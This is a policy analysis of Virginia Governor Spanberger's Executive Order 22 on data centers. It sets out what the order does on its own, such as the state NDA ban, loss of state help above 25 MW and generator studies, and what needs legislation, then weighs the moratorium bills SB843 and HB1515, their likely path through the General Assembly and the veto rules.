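Developers often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) while choosing a site. The order's most immediate instruction bars agencies under the governor from signing or requiring new NDAs that hide important facts about a proposed commercial data center, such as public incentives, resource demands and effects on the community, according to All Virginia News' *Spanberger's EO 22 Rewrites Virginia's Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026). The ban does not bind counties, cities or towns, which often negotiate with developers themselves, so it would not have made Botetourt County discuss its deal with Google in public.

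The order also withdraws some state help from new data centers that expect to need 25 MW or more. The Virginia Economic Development Partnership, which recruits companies to the state, can no longer assist them through a program that prepares land for development or through expedited permitting. Developers can still build with the same approvals as before, but they may have to wait longer or pay for more of the site work themselves.

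The order requires agencies to speed up noise regulations for data centers and study the combined effects of their backup generators. The study will cover how many generators there are, what fuel they use, how long they run and how closely they are clustered. It could be useful in Data Center Alley, because DEQ issues air permits site by site, and a problem caused by dozens of neighboring sites may not show up in any single permit. The state energy agency must also write criteria for identifying areas where cooling water is scarce. The order already names one, the Eastern Virginia Groundwater Management Area.

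The state's chief energy officer has 120 days, until January 16, 2027, to produce a toolkit for local governments. It will suggest questions to ask developers about electricity, water, generators, noise, traffic and community benefits. The toolkit could help a county that has never reviewed a data center, but it gives the county no new powers. The county would still have to approve the site plan for a by-right project.

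The order's task force deals with artificial intelligence issues, including job losses, privacy and cybersecurity. The state's chief transformation officer, the governor's counsel and the secretary of administration lead it. Its reported duties don't include deciding where data centers should go or how much power Virginia should supply to them. The governor has therefore not assigned that planning to anyone, and SB843 doesn't assign it either.

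### What needs legislation or another regulator

The best-known part of Spanberger's plan would end by-right approval for data centers that use more than 25 MW. *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia's Data Center Boom* (Krishnan, 2026) describes this as something the plan "would" do, which is almost certainly right, because localities get their zoning powers from state law, which a governor cannot rewrite by executive order. *Virginia's Data Center Crossroads* (Bearing Drift, 2026), a blog post, says Spanberger's executive order itself ends by-right approval for these data centers.

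Bearing Drift makes the same mistake about some other parts of the package. The table separates the main instructions already in force from changes that someone else would have to make.

| Subject | In force under the order | Needs further action |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | State agencies may not sign new NDAs that hide important facts | The legislature would have to ban local NDAs |
| Approvals | New projects of 25 MW or more lose some state help | The legislature would have to end by-right approval above 25 MW |
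| Environment | Agencies must study generators and speed up noise rules | Regulators would have to adopt the rules |
| Household bills | The chief energy officer must seek ways to protect households | The SCC, PJM or the legislature would have to change who pays |
| Penalties | None reported | The legislature would have to double the electricity tax for operators that miss clean-energy standards |

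*Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026) lists the local NDA ban among the governor's legislative proposals. Bearing Drift is the source for the doubled tax. To enact it, legislators would also have to extend the electricity tax, which ends before July 2028.

Spanberger has little direct control over household electricity bills, because the General Assembly elects the SCC's members and federal regulators oversee PJM. She can argue before the SCC, though, and did so in the case about data centers' transmission costs, according to a release from her office.

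Ending by-right approval above 25 MW would affect many projects, since the Piedmont Environmental Council has said most new proposals need between 60 and 90 MW. It would change little in Loudoun and Prince William, which have already ended by-right approval. In other counties, supervisors would gain the power to refuse a large data center or negotiate its terms, but a board that wanted the tax revenue could still approve one.

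Suppose a developer proposes a 100 MW data center in 2028 on land where zoning now allows it by right. The governor's proposal would let the supervisors approve it after a public hearing, but SB843 would bar them from approving it until July 2030. A 20 MW data center would still be allowed by right under the governor's proposal, but SB843 would stop it unless the bill has a minimum size.

The governor's proposal would also have to address projects already under way. The order leaves existing approvals in place, and former US attorney John Fishwick told the television station WSLS that the wording of any new law would determine whether it applied to them, All Virginia News reported. Loudoun's dispute over its 23 exempted projects shows how hard it can be to settle that wording.

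### Whether Spanberger could order a pause herself

Spanberger would find it harder to order a pause than the governors of New York and Texas did. Virginia's constitution forbids anyone to suspend a law without the consent of the people's representatives, and in 2016 the state's supreme court relied on that rule to strike down an earlier governor's blanket order on voting rights.

If Spanberger ordered DEQ to hold every data center's air permit, she would risk the same result, because state law governs how the agency decides permit applications. She could more safely withdraw help the state has no duty to give, as Executive Order 22 does. She has no general power to stop a county board from voting on a rezoning. Spotsylvania's supervisors were therefore probably asking for something only the General Assembly can grant.

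### What she has said about a moratorium

In a July 2026 interview with Politico, Spanberger defended the industry as important to the economy and national security. She described data center bans as "walking away from the table," according to the Washington Examiner's *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans* (2026). She had just signed the budget that taxes data centers' electricity, and she said the budget made them pay their fair share while preserving the industry. In a release about the interview, the Virginia Governor's Office also emphasized protecting air quality and ratepayers.

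She made those remarks about bans in general, three months before Perry released SB843, so they do not commit her to vetoing a pause with a fixed end date. Her decision in September to leave a moratorium out of her plan is somewhat better evidence that she would oppose one. Environmental groups and residents had spent weeks demanding a moratorium while the state refined the plan's details, Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported. If she had objected only to permanent bans, she could have included a short pause then.

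### Critics of the governor's plan

Critics of the plan mainly object that it lets approvals continue while the state writes new rules. The Southwest Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance, a residents' group, welcomed the order but objected that it would not stop projects already under way, such as Google's proposed campus in Botetourt County. The group called for a special session and a moratorium.

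Some legislators who support a pause have the same doubts. The Alexandria Brief's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026) links the new moratorium bills to a feeling that the governor's plan doesn't go far enough. Even lowkell, who called the package "really excellent overall," noted that it lacked the pause many people wanted and that its success would depend on how well the state carried it out.

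The critics are right that the order does not stop any project. But SB843's moratorium would not start until July 2027, so a campus that obtained its local and state approvals before then could go ahead under either plan. A special session in the fall of 2026 could have started a pause sooner. Virginia laws passed in a special session normally take effect on the first day of the fourth month after the month the session ends, so a pause passed in a session that ended in October could have started on February 1, 2027. The governor may call a special session, and must do so if two-thirds of the members of each chamber ask for one. With the regular session about to open, a special session would now save little time.

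The General Assembly could combine SB843's moratorium with the work Spanberger's plan assigns to state agencies. The plan includes no pause, and SB843, as reported, assigns no work to anyone. A shorter moratorium that ended when particular rules were finished would address the critics' complaint more directly than either proposal. Someone would still have to decide how much data center growth the grid can support, because neither the toolkit nor the noise rules will settle that.

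### HB1515 and the other moratorium bills

By mid-October 2026, SB843 was part of what Williamsburg Yorktown Daily called a "slate" of bills to halt data center development. The only other bill whose terms are clear is HB1515, which Delegate Irene Shin, a Fairfax County Democrat, introduced in January 2026.

HB1515 would forbid localities to give final approval to a rezoning, special exception, special use permit, site plan or plan of development for a new data center. It does not cover state agencies, so DEQ could keep issuing air permits and the SCC could keep approving power lines.

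| | SB843 | HB1515 |
|---|---|---|
| Patrons | Perry and Roem | Shin |
| Local approvals | Barred | Final approvals barred |
| State approvals | Barred | Unaffected |
| Start | July 1, 2027 | Probably July 1, 2027, if it passes in the 2027 session |
| End | July 1, 2030 | When utilities have met all pending data center connection requests, or July 1, 2028, whichever is earlier |
| Longest possible pause | Three years | One year |
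| Status in early December 2026 | Filed for 2027 | Carried over from 2026 |

The pause in HB1515 could have lasted two years if legislators had passed the bill in 2026. The end date in the Virginia General Assembly's text has not changed, so the delay has cut the longest possible pause to one year. Legislators would have to amend the date to restore the second year.

The first end condition, which ties the pause to the grid, would probably never take effect, because connections take so long that utilities are very unlikely to clear the whole list by July 2028. The bill also doesn't specify whether a request that arrives during the pause counts as "pending." If it does, and legislators removed the fixed end date, new requests could extend the moratorium indefinitely.

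The condition is also unclear about which connections count. It refers to "interconnection to distribution service," but large data centers usually connect to high-voltage transmission lines. A developer might argue that utilities had to clear only requests for lower-voltage connections, which could end the pause sooner. A county could reply that a data center on a transmission line is still a retail customer of the local utility.

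HB1515 could hurt developers who already have approvals because it would put the moratorium in the first article of Virginia's planning and zoning chapter, outside the article that protects vested rights. Developers could still argue on constitutional grounds, but they would lose one of their easier arguments.

At Dominion's recent pace of connections, HB1515's one-year pause would delay about 0.4 GW of actual demand, a third as much as SB843 would. That would make little difference to the regional power shortage. HB1515 makes more sense as a way to give counties time to rewrite their zoning, though Loudoun County's rewrite is taking about two years.

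The House Rules Committee carried HB1515 over to the 2027 session by voice vote on February 6, 2026, two weeks after Shin offered it. BillTrack50 records that action but also lists the bill as dead on March 14, when the 2026 session ended. A carried-over bill stays available for the next session, but the committee has to take it up again, and many never get another vote. Because the committee used a voice vote, no roll call shows which members wanted to pass the bill.

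The 2026 session also considered more selective pauses. That February, Cardinal News' *new governor could see new versions of old bills* (2026) identified two proposals that could have stopped new data centers from opening, depending on grid connections, environmental and health effects, and costs to other customers. HB1515 fits the grid-connection condition, and the other conditions resemble the tests in HB155 and SB619.

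### SB843's path through the Senate and House

As of December 5, 2026, neither chamber has voted on SB843, which is awaiting the session that opens on January 13, 2027. The constitution allows 30 days for sessions in odd-numbered years, which legislators usually extend to about 46, so the session will probably end in late February.

A Senate committee would have to approve the bill first. The bill could plausibly go to Local Government, which handles zoning, or Commerce and Labor, which handles utilities, because it would restrict both kinds of decision. The full Senate would then have to pass it by about early February, when each chamber finishes its own bills and turns to the other's. A House committee would have only a few weeks to hear it before a House vote. If the House changed the bill, both chambers would have to agree on a single text.

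An ordinary bill needs a majority of the members voting in each chamber. Democrats held a 21 to 19 majority in the Senate during the 2026 session. If every senator voted and one Democrat joined all the Republicans in opposing SB843, the vote would be tied at 20 to 20, and the Democratic lieutenant governor, Ghazala Hashmi, could break the tie to pass it.

Perry might not have to rely on Democrats alone. SB619 passed the Senate 23 to 16, so at least two Republicans must have voted for state review of large data centers. But senators who would let the SCC refuse some projects might not want to stop all of them. Scott Surovell, the Democratic majority leader, had doubts even about a certificate requirement.

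The House has a larger Democratic majority than the Senate, but these bills have had more trouble there. Democrats won 64 of its 100 seats in November 2025, so SB843 could pass without any Republicans even if 13 Democrats voted no. In 2026, however, House members postponed SB339, shelved SB619 and carried over HB1515 without sending any to a floor vote. Before the House considered the two Senate bills, a page supporting them, Action Network's *Governor Spanberger Needs to Support Data Center Bills*, asked people to lobby Spanberger because the House had already killed related bills.

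The 9 to 0 subcommittee vote against SB619 is a particularly bad sign for SB843. Democrats control the House's committees, so Perry can't blame Republicans for that result. The same members may see a moratorium as more extreme than a certificate requirement. They might instead prefer a moratorium because it would expire, unlike the requirement, but nothing they did with HB1515 suggests that.

### Supporters, opponents and possible allies

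Roem is SB843's other patron, so the bill has a sponsor from each of the two counties with the most to gain or lose from it. Spotsylvania's supervisors and the Piedmont Environmental Council had called for a statewide pause before Perry released the bill. The council wanted the pause tied to reforms, so it may seek to change SB843's fixed end date.

Delegate John McAuliff could be an important ally in the House. McAuliff, a Democrat whose district covers parts of western Loudoun and Fauquier, unseated a Republican in 2025 after a campaign that focused heavily on data centers. Many of his voters are also Perry's constituents. His campaign is a reason to expect him to support stricter rules, but not necessarily a three-year ban.

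Thomas and Srinivasan hoped to bring back their certificate bills in 2027. Those bills could help SB843 by keeping attention on the grid, or compete with it for the votes of legislators who want to act without imposing a moratorium. The governor's proposals would give those legislators a third option, which they could expect her to sign.

The Data Center Coalition opposed both HB155 and Loudoun's much narrower pause, so it is likely to oppose SB843. Construction unions could have more influence on Democratic legislators. Union members would lose work if approvals stopped, while Spanberger's plan promises apprenticeships and encourages agreements that set labor terms for a project.

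### The governor's choices and a veto

If both chambers passed SB843 near the end of the session, Spanberger would have 30 days after adjournment to act. She could sign the bill, veto it, propose amendments or let it become law without her signature. The General Assembly would return around early April to consider any veto or amendments.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, and those votes must also be a majority of the chamber's full membership. With everyone present, that means 27 senators and 67 delegates. Even if every Democrat voted to override the Democratic governor, supporters would need six Republicans in the Senate and three in the House. SB619 had the support of 23 senators, four fewer than an override would need.

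Spanberger might prefer to amend SB843, as she did SB253, the 2026 bill on who pays for large users' power. She could propose a shorter pause, exempt projects that help the grid, or replace the moratorium with parts of her own plan. Legislators can accept such amendments by a simple majority. If they rejected them, the original bill would go back to her, and a veto then would be final because the legislature would have adjourned.

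Supporters would also struggle to start the ban earlier. A regular-session law can take effect before July 1 only if it declares an emergency and four-fifths of the members voting in each chamber agree. If everyone votes, that means 32 senators and 80 delegates, more than are needed to override a veto. Developers can therefore expect to have until the end of June 2027 to get approvals, even if SB843 passes easily.

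### The November 2027 elections

All 40 Senate and 100 House seats, including Perry's and Roem's, are on the ballot in November 2027. If SB843 became law, it would have been in force for four months by then. If it failed, opponents of data centers could make each legislator's vote an issue.

An election year could push members either way. A delegate from a suburb next to a new data center campus might welcome the chance to vote for a pause. A delegate whose rural county expects a large tax payment, or who depends on support from construction unions or the industry, might not. Committee leaders could spare members the choice by keeping the bill from reaching the floor.

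But legislators cannot postpone SB843 the way the Rules Committee postponed HB1515. Virginia allows bills to carry over from an even-numbered year to the following odd-numbered year, but not into the next legislature. If SB843 fails in 2027, its supporters will have to file a new bill for the January 2028 session, when newly elected members will take their seats.

Spanberger will still be governor then, but her term ends in January 2030 and Virginia governors cannot serve consecutive terms. If SB843 passes with its current dates, the moratorium will end that July, and the next governor will have one regular session to ask legislators to extend it before it expires.
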